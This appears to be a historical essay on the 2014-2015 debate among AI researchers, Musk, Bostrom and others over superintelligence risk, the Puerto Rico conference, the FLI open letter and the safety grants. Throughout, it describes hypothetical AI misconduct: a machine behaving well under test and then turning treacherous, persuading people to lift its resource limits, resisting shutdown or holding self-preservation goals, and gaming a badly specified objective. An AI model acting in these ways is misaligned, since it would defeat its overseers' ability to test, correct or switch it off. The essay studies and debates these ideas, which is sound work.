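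Russell gave the same answer in engineering terms when he replied to Brooks and others in that discussion. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A machine's choices may affect more quantities than its designer included in its objective. A machine that maximizes the objective will often drive the omitted quantities to extreme values, because doing so may raise the objective slightly and carries no penalty. If people care about one of those quantities, the result may be terrible. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, writing that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A driverless taxi designed only to minimize journey time, for instance, would have no reason to slow down near a school.

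In Russell's account, the machine does not need a will, because a person chooses the objective and the machine pursues it. MIRI gave a real example of a program doing great damage without ill intent. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in forty-five minutes and lost the firm $440 million. But the program did not gather resources or protect itself from being switched off. MIRI had only reasoning and analogies to support the part of Bostrom's argument that predicts such behavior.

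Etzioni's distinction is still somewhat relevant if "autonomy" means acting without a person approving each step. Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to choose its own goals, but it does require something like this weaker kind of autonomy. A calculator is harmless partly because it only displays a number and leaves people to act on it.

On the forum LessWrong, where SeekingEternity (2014) had posted a link to Etzioni's essay, readers argued about how long a very intelligent machine would remain a problem solver without becoming an agent. A commenter called Kawoomba held that a general problem solver is one loop of code away from being an agent. A program that returns a plan becomes an agent once someone adds instructions to carry out the plan, check the result and request the next plan. Another commenter, chaosmage, agreed but thought that Bostrom's side had not shown this rigorously,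 and that telling stories about paperclips let people like Etzioni avoid the issue.

Kawoomba's point makes the calculator a poor reassurance, because people often have good reasons to let machines act unsupervised. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, gave the example of traffic lights in *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms We Design* (2015). He noted that they replaced policemen directing traffic and that society accepted some errors in exchange. He expected people to go on making such trades.

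*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's response to news reports about Musk and Hawking, prompted the Edge discussion that Pinker, Brooks and Russell joined. Lanier would have left intelligence out of the debate altogether. He imagined swarms of cheap killer drones and asked whether it mattered if teenagers or an AI had sent them. He thought it did not, since the drones did the killing and society would have to control them either way. Muehlhauser answered that Lanier might as well say humans rule the planet because of their hands. Lanier's advice is sensible for drones, but controlling a list of dangerous devices would not be enough against Bostrom's machine, which could persuade people to act for it or design new equipment.

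Etzioni surveyed AI researchers in 2016 to support his view, and in 2018 he was still telling a conference audience that worry about superintelligence was a fringe position among AI scientists.

### Dietterich's four steps

At the start of 2015, Edge published almost 200 short essays answering its annual question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* The prompt quoted Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race and mentioned Bostrom. One of the essays was by Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University who later wrote on the subject with Eric Horvitz.

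Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objected to the word "explosion". It suggested a nuclear chain reaction, as though researchers were piling up a substance called "Smartonium" that would go off once they had enough of it. He argued that an intelligence explosion could not happen by accident, because someone would have to build a system able to do four things over and over:

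1. **Experiment on the world.** Without experiments a system could not get beyond what people already know, since pure reasoning is enough only in special cases such as mathematics. Dietterich considered this step feasible, and some "automated scientists" already existed.
2. **Discover shortcuts.** On the understanding of the time, the cost of solving most interesting reasoning problems grew exponentially with their size. Progress came from finding some simplifying structure that avoided this growth, and the system would have to keep finding new ones.
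3. **Design and build new computing devices and algorithms** that use the shortcuts. Dietterich thought this feasible too, and researchers had already automated some algorithm design.
4. **Give the new devices autonomy and resources**, so that they could repeat all four steps and produce still more powerful "offspring". He wrote, "I know of no system that has done this."

He considered only the fourth step dangerous. Most offspring would fail, as most new devices do at first, but he could not rule out an explosion if there were enough attempts. He then considered where the process could be stopped. The shortcuts might run out, but few computer scientists would say that their research had reached its limits. Governments might regulate the automated design of computers and algorithms, but this would be hard to enforce. He therefore proposed a safeguard at the fourth step, which was to limit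 the resources that an automated designer could give to the devices it designed.

Dietterich began by rejecting the popular picture, but he ended with a position close to Bostrom's. His four steps describe what a system would have to do to reach Bostrom's crossover point, where it contributes most of the effort to improve itself. He also concluded, "We must not grant autonomy to systems that we do not understand", which is much of what Bostrom was asking for.

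They differed over how hard it would be to follow that rule. Dietterich dismissed as great science fiction the objection that a devious system might talk people into giving it more resources. Engineers limit the resources of new systems every day when they test them, he wrote. That works for systems no cleverer than the engineers, but in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the machine behaves well under test, so the engineers see no reason to keep the limits on. Dietterich's safeguard would also have to hold everywhere, which is harder when a rival gains by lifting the limits. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whose Edge essay is excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, expected every large company and government to feel forced to use generally intelligent machines once they became feasible.

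### Replies that took on the book

Norvig's Edge essay addressed Bostrom by name. Norvig thought that Good's idea of an intelligence explosion treated intelligence as a "monolithic superpower". He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind working a thousand times faster would not have found one either. He agreed that a machine with the wrong objective would give the wrong results. But he saw this as a general design problem, citing the United States Constitution, whose error about slavery took a civil war to correct. The example isn't very reassuring, because a superintelligence might not let anyone correct the error.

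Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the most thorough early reply, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014). He dated this review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* October 23, 2014, the day before Musk spoke at MIT, and it does not mention Musk, Hawking or Gates. Davis praised Bostrom's survey of possible routes to superintelligence as the best he had seen, but argued against the premises of Bostrom's case that it would be dangerous.

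Davis argued that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff treats intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought the argument was much weaker without it. He also doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to relate to people as people relate to mice. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?", since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them.

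MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from February 2015, called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques MIRI had seen, but said he had overstated several of Bostrom's claims. The mathematics, for example, was only for illustration. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, and MIRI replied that saving time was the worry. A mind working a million times faster than a human scientist could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. But MIRI granted that such a mind might still have to wait for people to build a particle accelerator. Dietterich's first step matters here because most sciences advance by experiment, and faster thinking does not shorten experiments.

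Davis also thought that ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. A machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, so he did not see why it would be hard to make the machine follow that morality. He proposed naming a group of admirable dead people, whom the machine could not influence, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He also proposed hiding an off switch inside the machine, possibly attached to a small grenade.

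MIRI replied that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. It added that if programmers wrote the rule before the machine was intelligent, they would have to define terms like "disapprove" in code themselves, and if they waited until the machine could interpret the rule for them, they would already have to trust it. The exchange was about the central question in Bostrom's argument, whether people can give a capable machine the goals they intend. Neither side could settle that question in 2015 because nobody had such a machine to test.

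However, Davis had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he did not think they would need to affect any work in the foreseeable future. Such restrictions would go further than Musk's request for some regulatory oversight.

Other computer scientists who wrote for Edge ranged from scornful to worried. MIRI's digest has excerpts from 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers. Roger Schank, a longtime language researcher, wrote that nobody could produce a machine that anyone should be frightened of. Tomaso Poggio of MIT saw little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine, because he considered intelligence a set of solutions to separate problems, but he suggested constant monitoring, perhaps by an international body. Steve Omohundro, whose work on the "drives" of rational machines Russell cited alongside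 Bostrom's, expected most systems to resist being turned off unless their designers took great care. DeepMind's founders blamed Hollywood for the doomsday images and said reality was less extreme, although one of them, Demis Hassabis, had warned Musk about superintelligence in 2012. The essays are not a representative sample of opinion in the field, because Edge chose whom to invite and four of the 32 came from MIRI's own advisers and staff.

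Russell wrote in his Edge essay that AI research had always tried to make machines better at pursuing an objective and left the choice of objective to someone else, so a more capable machine would not necessarily make better decisions. He proposed research on machines that learn what people value by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want any itself. Russell did not expect this to be easy, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed. But he thought companies would pay for the work, because household robots and driverless cars would need it long before anyone built a superintelligence.

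### Dinner at Zuckerberg's house

Musk also heard the researchers' objections in person. On November 19, 2014, Mark Zuckerberg invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California, with two leading researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. The guests included Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory. The dinner stayed private until Metz (2018) described it in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

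Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist, and the Facebook group tried throughout the meal to change Musk's mind, without success. LeCun remembered Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so it isn't clear which arguments the researchers used, or whether Musk brought up Bostrom's reasoning or only his conclusion. Metz summed up Musk's fear as machines that "could turn against us" and pointed to *The Terminator*, but that is the reporter's wording.

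A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Musk evidently still respected LeCun's judgment of people, and the request fits his public distinction between narrow systems and "deep intelligence". LeCun's forecasts were less dependable. In January 2016, two weeks before DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, LeCun said that a machine capable of this was unlikely to exist.

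## The January 2015 open letter and Musk's ten million dollars

While Edge was publishing its January essays, several of the same researchers, including Norvig, Russell, Dietterich and Poggio, signed an open letter in favor of research on AI safety. Etzioni signed it a month after he had compared AI to a calculator, and LeCun signed it two months after the dinner with Musk at Zuckerberg's house. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that Max Tegmark and several others had started in 2014. Tegmark, its president, was one of the physicists who had written the May article with Hawking. Another founder, the engineer Jaan Tallinn, had helped create Skype.

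### The conference in Puerto Rico

The letter grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk supported the conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organizing committee had eleven members, and all but two worked in AI. They included Russell, Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel six years earlier.

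The organizers of the San Juan meeting invited no reporters and promised to share nobody's remarks without permission. They wanted researchers to speak candidly, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and they gave the press no notice of the meeting, which they had been planning for at least six months. As a result, outsiders can't tell who argued for what or whether anyone changed their mind.

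The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) has biographies of more than 70 participants in the meeting. By a rough count, about two dozen were established AI researchers, and perhaps ten of those worked mainly on machine learning, among them Dietterich, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, and Ilya Sutskever of Google, a former student of Hinton's. The others were economists, philosophers, lawyers, physicists, investors, students, and staff of the small institutes that already studied the control problem. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Ng and Etzioni are not on the list. The meeting brought together part of the AI profession and the people who had been worrying about superintelligence for years, including Bostrom and Musk.

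Superintelligence took up only part of the program. Separate long sessions dealt with jobs, with when and how human-level AI might arrive, and with law and ethics. In the session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Selman, who doubted the explosion, spoke alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk, who feared it. The participants issued no forecast or joint position on the question. CRASSH, a research center at Cambridge, reported that the conference had produced research priorities covering technical, legal and economic problems.

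### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute released the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on Sunday, January 11. It is short and mostly cheerful. The signatories held that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would probably grow, and that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable". Researchers should therefore work on making AI beneficial as well as capable, to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The signatories mainly asked for research on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

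The darkest word in the letter is "pitfalls". The words "superintelligence", "extinction" and "intelligence explosion" do not appear in it, and the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or regulate AI. They agreed with Bostrom that people should work on control in advance, but a reader could accept that conclusion while rejecting every step of his argument for it.

The attached research document had more to it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which AI Magazine printed that winter, began with short-term work. Daniel Dewey, the second author, was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. The three listed questions about unemployment, the legal liability of driverless cars, privacy and autonomous weapons, the subject of a separate letter from the Future of Life Institute in July. They then divided the technical work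 into four kinds:

- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties, or "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted, or "Did I build the right system?"
- **Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

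The first two differ because a verification theorem is conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behavior satisfies requirements ψ. Even with a flawless proof, the system may do harm because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is given the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

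The long-term part covered machines that surpass people in most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which is worth a modest premium even though the house probably won't burn down. They did not argue that such machines were likely, but they thought few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible. This argument shrewdly avoided the dispute over when the machines would arrive. However, it justifies only modest spending, and someone as sure as Brooks that they were centuries away could still have declined to fund the research.

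In the same part, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" covered instrumental convergence. It proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people switch them off or give them a different task, and experiments on simple systems to learn when gathering resources is the best strategy. It also described an obstacle to checking machines that rewrite themselves. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that a similar system is reliable. Musk, Hawking and Gates did not mention instrumental convergence in their warnings, but it was a research topic in this document, which was attached to a letter that Hinton and LeCun signed.

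Skeptics could find support in the agenda too. The authors quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. They cited a 2000 paper by Russell and Andrew Ng on machines that learn people's preferences by watching them, and a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni on the need to make autonomous programs safe. Some people still called the agenda "anti-AI", a description the authors said they "vigorously contest".

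### Who signed

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed when the institute released the letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total passed 6,000 by March and eventually 11,000. The later totals are weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because anyone could sign, and filmmakers, journalists and health workers did. The names that the institute singled out are better evidence, and they include most of the researchers whom reporters quoted as skeptics in these years.

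| Researcher | Among the named signatories? | Other connection |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Yes | Not on the list of conference participants |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Not on the list of conference participants |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Not on the list of conference participants |
| Oren Etzioni | Yes | The research document cites his 1994 paper |
| Thomas Dietterich | Yes | Spoke on a conference panel; won a grant |
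| Eric Horvitz | Yes | On the conference's organizing committee |
| Andrew Ng | No | The research document cites his 2000 paper |
| Manuela Veloso | No | Won a grant |

Veloso was a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon and a past president of AAAI. She and Ng are also missing from the longer list of early signatories that AI Magazine printed with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Both lists are selections from thousands of names, so either of them may have signed.

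Researchers could sign the letter without sharing Bostrom's view of the danger. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales and an early signatory, wrote in The Conversation that AI that might threaten society's future was "likely still some way off". He said that researchers had been predicting it was 30 or 40 years away for the past 30 or 40 years, and that he would still give the same estimate. He thought climate change was more pressing. The two founders of Vicarious also signed, though their company had shown little concern about superintelligence.

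Etzioni kept criticizing Musk after signing the same letter. He complained to Inverse that Musk invested heavily in AI yet used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field". He was kinder to Bostrom in that article, describing him as a philosopher thinking on a long time scale, and he saw merit in investigating the subject rationally.

Staff at the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose Open Philanthropy Project was about to fund work in this area, wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that they did not know how far the signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. If the signatories did, GiveWell reasoned, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, signing without a public disclaimer suggested that experts had not engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern.

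GiveWell's argument deserves some suspicion because it reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts. It leaves out the possibility that a signatory had considered the danger, thought it remote, and wanted the short-term research anyway. Walsh fits that description, and so does Etzioni, who had been interested in safe software agents for twenty years. The signatures establish only that leading researchers, including the three best-known names in deep learning, were willing to say publicly that making AI safe was a proper subject for research, in a letter also signed by Musk, Hawking and Bostrom.

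### How editors presented the letter

On the institute's list of prominent signatories, Musk comes 37th and Hawking 46th, behind many AI researchers, but news editors put the two famous names first. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* opened with them and played a clip of Hawking's December warning. Its first sentence, about ensuring that AI benefits mankind, described the letter fairly, but its headline was wrong because nobody had pledged to rein in anything. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though it said that this was decades away.

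Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute, who had been in San Juan and had signed the letter, quoted other examples in *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (2015): "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers" and "Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn". IndustryWeek's *Scientists Urge Artificial Intelligence Safety Focus* (2015) had an accurate headline, though it too put Hawking, Tallinn and Musk ahead of the researchers. Even a Gizmodo article by a writer who had signed the letter presented it as a warning.

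The coverage dismayed some of the organizers. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, told Popular Science that they had wanted to show the public "a community of responsible people". Selman, who had contributed to both documents, said the purpose was partly to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Superintelligence was one thing to worry about, he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should work on it, perhaps starting with whether the danger was possible even in principle.

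Selman was describing his own side of a coalition. His co-organizers included Tegmark and Tallinn, who took the danger far more seriously, and both sides could sign the letter because its text was mild. For the same reason, reporters could read their own meaning into it. They already knew Hawking's and Musk's opinions, and the letter had been published by an organization whose stated purpose was preventing catastrophes. The Popular Science journalist who accused his colleagues of lying about the letter soon had to add an update, after Musk announced a large gift to the institute and said in a video, "You can construct scenarios where recovery of human civilization does not occur." He conceded that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

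### Where the money went

According to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, Musk made the announcement on January 15, four days after the letter came out. He committed $10 million for the institute to distribute as research grants. He gave the researchers' support as his reason, and the institute's July announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), repeated his words: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them. Musk had been giving warnings for months, so the letter can't have been what first worried him, but if his account is right, it gave him respected researchers to fund.

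At the end of March the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On July 1 the institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, who would share about $7 million over up to three years. Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that the panel could fund every proposal in its strongest group. The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's program for later.

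The largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), which leaves an average of about $160,000 for each of the others. Few of the projects that Kumar described dealt directly with superintelligence. One exception was a project by Benja Fallenstein of MIRI on keeping a superintelligent machine's interests in line with human values. Three teams would study how a machine could learn what people want by observing them. Veloso would work on systems that explain their decisions, and Dietterich on learning systems that notice when they are in a situation their designers did not anticipate. The grants also funded research on the economy, work on keeping weapons under human control, and a policy center at Oxford and Cambridge. In *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a report carried by the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom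 said the center would concentrate on the long-term effects of AI. The headline suggests that editors were still alarmist in July, when *Terminator Genisys* opened the same week.

Kumar's announcement and GiveWell's account name about ten of the project leaders. Dietterich had helped found the field of machine learning, and Russell, Veloso and Francesca Rossi, who was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, were senior figures in AI more broadly. Others were doctoral students, such as Owain Evans and Paul Christiano, or came from outside the field, such as Heather Roff, an ethicist who studied weapons. Press releases tend to name eminent people, so the 37 leaders as a group were probably less distinguished.

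GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) noted that deep learning, the part of the field advancing fastest, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. GiveWell's staff suspected that the small budgets were partly to blame. The organizers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and a long application for so little money may not have seemed worth the trouble. The staff had not asked the people who withdrew, so some may have left because they disliked the subject or its sponsor.

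GiveWell's account is useful because GiveWell saw the rejected proposals and had its own money at stake. It praised the applications overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones in the first round than the institute's estimate had implied. It also pointed out that the institute was trying to raise money from it at the time. GiveWell was not neutral either. One of its analysts was a friend and former colleague of Dewey, who helped run the competition, and Luke Muehlhauser had left MIRI to join GiveWell's staff. The institute also reviewed GiveWell's account before publication.

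Three hundred applications on short notice suggest that many academics were willing to take Musk's money and describe their work as AI safety, but they are poor evidence of what the applicants feared. GiveWell thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of the winning projects, so part of the work was ordinary research relabeled as AI safety. A system that explains itself or recognizes unfamiliar situations is useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Dietterich could take the grant without abandoning any of the views on the intelligence explosion that he had written for Edge.

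In *The AI Wars*, published on the institute's website in December, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly". The institute had organized the conference, the letter and the grants, so it had good reason to see the year as a turning point. But in reporting a debate at that month's main machine learning conference, Conn conceded that many researchers still weren't worried, and that they disagreed about when safety work should begin. LeCun and Ng considered human-level AI too distant to spend time on. Ng said he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, but he did not want to do it himself.

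## The dispute over expertise and hype, January to May 2015

LeCun and Ng had been telling reporters since the start of 2015 that superintelligence was too distant to worry about. After Gates joined Musk and Hawking in warning about it in late January, journalists wanted to know what people who built AI systems thought. The articles that followed carried complaints that the three men were not experts and that talk of superintelligence was hype, which had damaged AI before and could do so again.

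### What the researchers told Popular Science

A few days after Gates's answer on Reddit, the journalist Erik Sofge published interviews with LeCun, Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious in Popular Science, under the headline "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". He wrote that he had picked them for their work on machine learning, not for their published opinions. He concluded that if researchers like these gave superintelligence a low priority, nobody should let "random, unsupported comments" from a famous man persuade them otherwise.

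The interviewees were less dismissive than the headline. They told Sofge that nobody would create superintelligence "suddenly or by accident", as Dietterich had argued on Edge, and that even a machine as intelligent as a mouse was far off. In 2012, Bengio had called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm and added, "But ask me again in 10 years," according to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024).

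LeCun partly defended Musk. He told Sofge that the comparison with nuclear weapons was "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". That May, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted LeCun's fuller answer in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Slate Star Codex. In it, LeCun said Musk worried about threats to humanity in general, which was why Musk was building rockets. LeCun said an AI uprising might be very unlikely and very far in the future, but "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He wanted ethics panels for AI, like the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering was widely used. He added that, as Bengio had written, there was "quite a bit of time".

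LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, disagreed with Musk about how likely and how near the danger was. He agreed that people should prepare for it, though few readers would have guessed this from the headline.

How much the three men's lack of expertise matters depends on the claim. A machine learning researcher knows better than a physicist or a software executive what existing programs can't do, and why. That knowledge counts against anyone who says superintelligence is close. It is less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because the study Brooks cited had found that experts' past predictions looked much like everyone else's. It hardly bears on the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about what is logically possible. Bostrom was not an AI researcher either, but his critics could check his argument line by line, while Musk's remark about demons contained little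 to check.

### Naam's experts and Alexander's list

Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers for many years, made the complaint most directly in May 2015. In *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a guest article on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that as far as he knew, Musk, Hawking and Gates had not "worked substantially with AI". He had briefed Gates at Microsoft and said he greatly respected all three. He then quoted four people who did work on AI: Etzioni, LeCun, Ng, and Michael Littman, a computer science professor at Brown University.

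Littman thought developers should pay close attention to trading programs that might crash the economy and power grids that might overreact and shut down. But he considered it unrealistic to fear computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Naam argued that companies had good reason not to build conscious machines, because nobody would want a self-driving car with its own opinions, which might ask for a raise or refuse to enter certain neighborhoods.

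Naam's experts were well qualified, but Etzioni, Littman and Ng were all rejecting the idea of a machine that wakes up or acquires a will, which Bostrom's argument does not require. Naam's point about cars has the same weakness, because a car without opinions, like Russell's driverless taxi, can still pursue a badly chosen objective.

LeCun's quotation dealt with a different question, whether a benevolent superintelligent machine might "reprogram" itself and remove its safeguards. He said that most people who asked this were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists", which did not answer the question. Russell, an AI researcher, had helped write the January research document, which treated self-rewriting machines as an unsolved technical problem. Naam did not mention that LeCun and Etzioni had both signed the accompanying letter.

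Alexander wrote his post partly in reply to Naam. He recalled that when he became interested in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, he said, people asked for real experts instead. He accused Naam and the journalists of quoting the same few skeptics, and he offered his own list of experts.

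To get on Alexander's list, a researcher had to work in AI and machine learning and be highly prestigious, either as a full professor with many well-cited papers or as a respected scientist at a big company. They also needed to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is a popular name for the point when machines begin to improve themselves and surpass people. Alexander named ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

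| Researcher | Position or field | What Alexander cited |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley; AI textbook | Success in AI would bring huge risks as well as huge benefits |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago; machine learning and planning | Machines will inevitably design better versions of themselves, which is very dangerous |
| Hans Moravec | Formerly Carnegie Mellon; robotics | Machines will match people by 2040 and surpass them by 2050, and he welcomes it |
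| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s, after which the risks start to matter in practice |
| Steve Omohundro | Formerly University of Illinois; machine vision | Advanced systems will share certain basic drives |
| Murray Shanahan | Imperial College London; cognitive robotics | Superintelligence could follow human-level AI quickly and is both a threat and an opportunity |
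| Marcus Hutter | Australian National University; theory of learning | A technological explosion may come this century and could make an individual life worth less |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | University of Lugano; neural networks | An intelligence explosion within decades if trends continue; Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta; learning by trial and error | Superintelligent "slaves" would become superintelligent adversaries |
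| Andrew Davison | Imperial College London; robot vision | Superhuman AI perhaps within 20 to 30 years |

Ten such names disprove the claim that no genuine AI researcher worried about superintelligence. Legg, Schmidhuber and Sutton had all built or invented the kind of learning system Sofge meant when he wrote about people who "grapple with making systems that work at all".

The list is weaker evidence of alarm than its length suggests. Alexander's rule used "and/or", so a researcher could qualify by expecting superintelligence soon without fearing it. Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs, and Davison wrote mainly about speed, though he said he was not in the "super-optimistic camp". Alexander relied on Amazon's descriptions of Moravec's and Shanahan's books. McAllester's strongest words came from a newspaper, and on his own blog he expected the early stages of general AI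 to be safe and useful for experiments. Alexander also thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help, so one side of the dispute had a part in making the list.

Alexander and Naam each chose people for what they had said, so their lists can't show how common either opinion was. Measuring that would require a survey. Alexander cited one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, but conceded that people who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer it.

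A commenter called Harald K raised the further doubt that people who believe in thinking machines may be more likely to go into AI, just as people who believe in life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that if critics call worried researchers biased and worried outsiders ignorant, "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter, Steve Johnson, answered that two groups can be unreliable for different reasons. Johnson was right about the logic, but if neither group's opinion counts, credentials can't decide the dispute and a critic has to deal with the argument itself.

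Experts also change their minds, and anyone who had dismissed the danger on Bengio's authority would have had to do the same. In January 2016 MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) introduced an interview with him by stating that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines were "misunderstanding the state of computer science". By October 2025 he was warning that companies could bring about human extinction by building machines with "preservation goals" of their own, as Fortune (2025) reported. Self-preservation is the first intermediate aim on Bostrom's list.

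### How much the two sides agreed

Alexander worried that his list would suggest a deeply divided field. He thought the skeptics kept arguing that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI or could see a path to it, and that a ban on AI research would be foolish. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the movement against AI risk did too. In his summary, skeptics and believers both thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic, but they emphasized different points.

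Alexander's best evidence was LeCun's defense of Musk and Horvitz's interview with National Public Radio. Horvitz compared the idea that a virtual receptionist might take over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he said the stakes were high enough to justify some work even if the chance of such scenarios was small. Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute welcomed Alexander's conclusion, and in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) she summarized it as agreement among researchers that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

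That is fair to Horvitz and mostly fair to LeCun, although LeCun was not entirely consistent. He had recommended to Sofge that precautionary measures be designed, which sounds like acting on the risk. But a commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) summarized a later talk in which LeCun apparently said people should discuss the risk but not yet act on it.

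Alexander's summary does not fit Musk, who wanted far more than a few bright people. He had asked for regulatory oversight and for vastly more effort on safety than on advancing AI. The summary does not fit Ng either. Alexander claimed that the two sides disagreed about when to start preparing, not about when human-level AI would arrive. But Legg expected it in the mid-2020s, whereas Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, and this forecast was one of Ng's main reasons for leaving the problem alone. The forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* distinguished more carefully among the skeptics. In its author's view, LeCun and Bengio considered advanced AI far off but approved of research on long-term safety, while Ng considered it so far off that forecasting was useless.

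Alexander did see one serious disagreement, over the speed of an intelligence explosion. Researchers can deal with problems as they appear if machines improve gradually, but they have to finish the work beforehand if machines go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He saw little sign that most researchers with opinions on the subject had understood the possibility of such a rapid jump. He pointed out that one of Naam's experts had said reassuringly that smart computers won't create their own goals, when anyone who had read Bostrom would know that "this is exactly the problem".

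### Overpopulation on Mars

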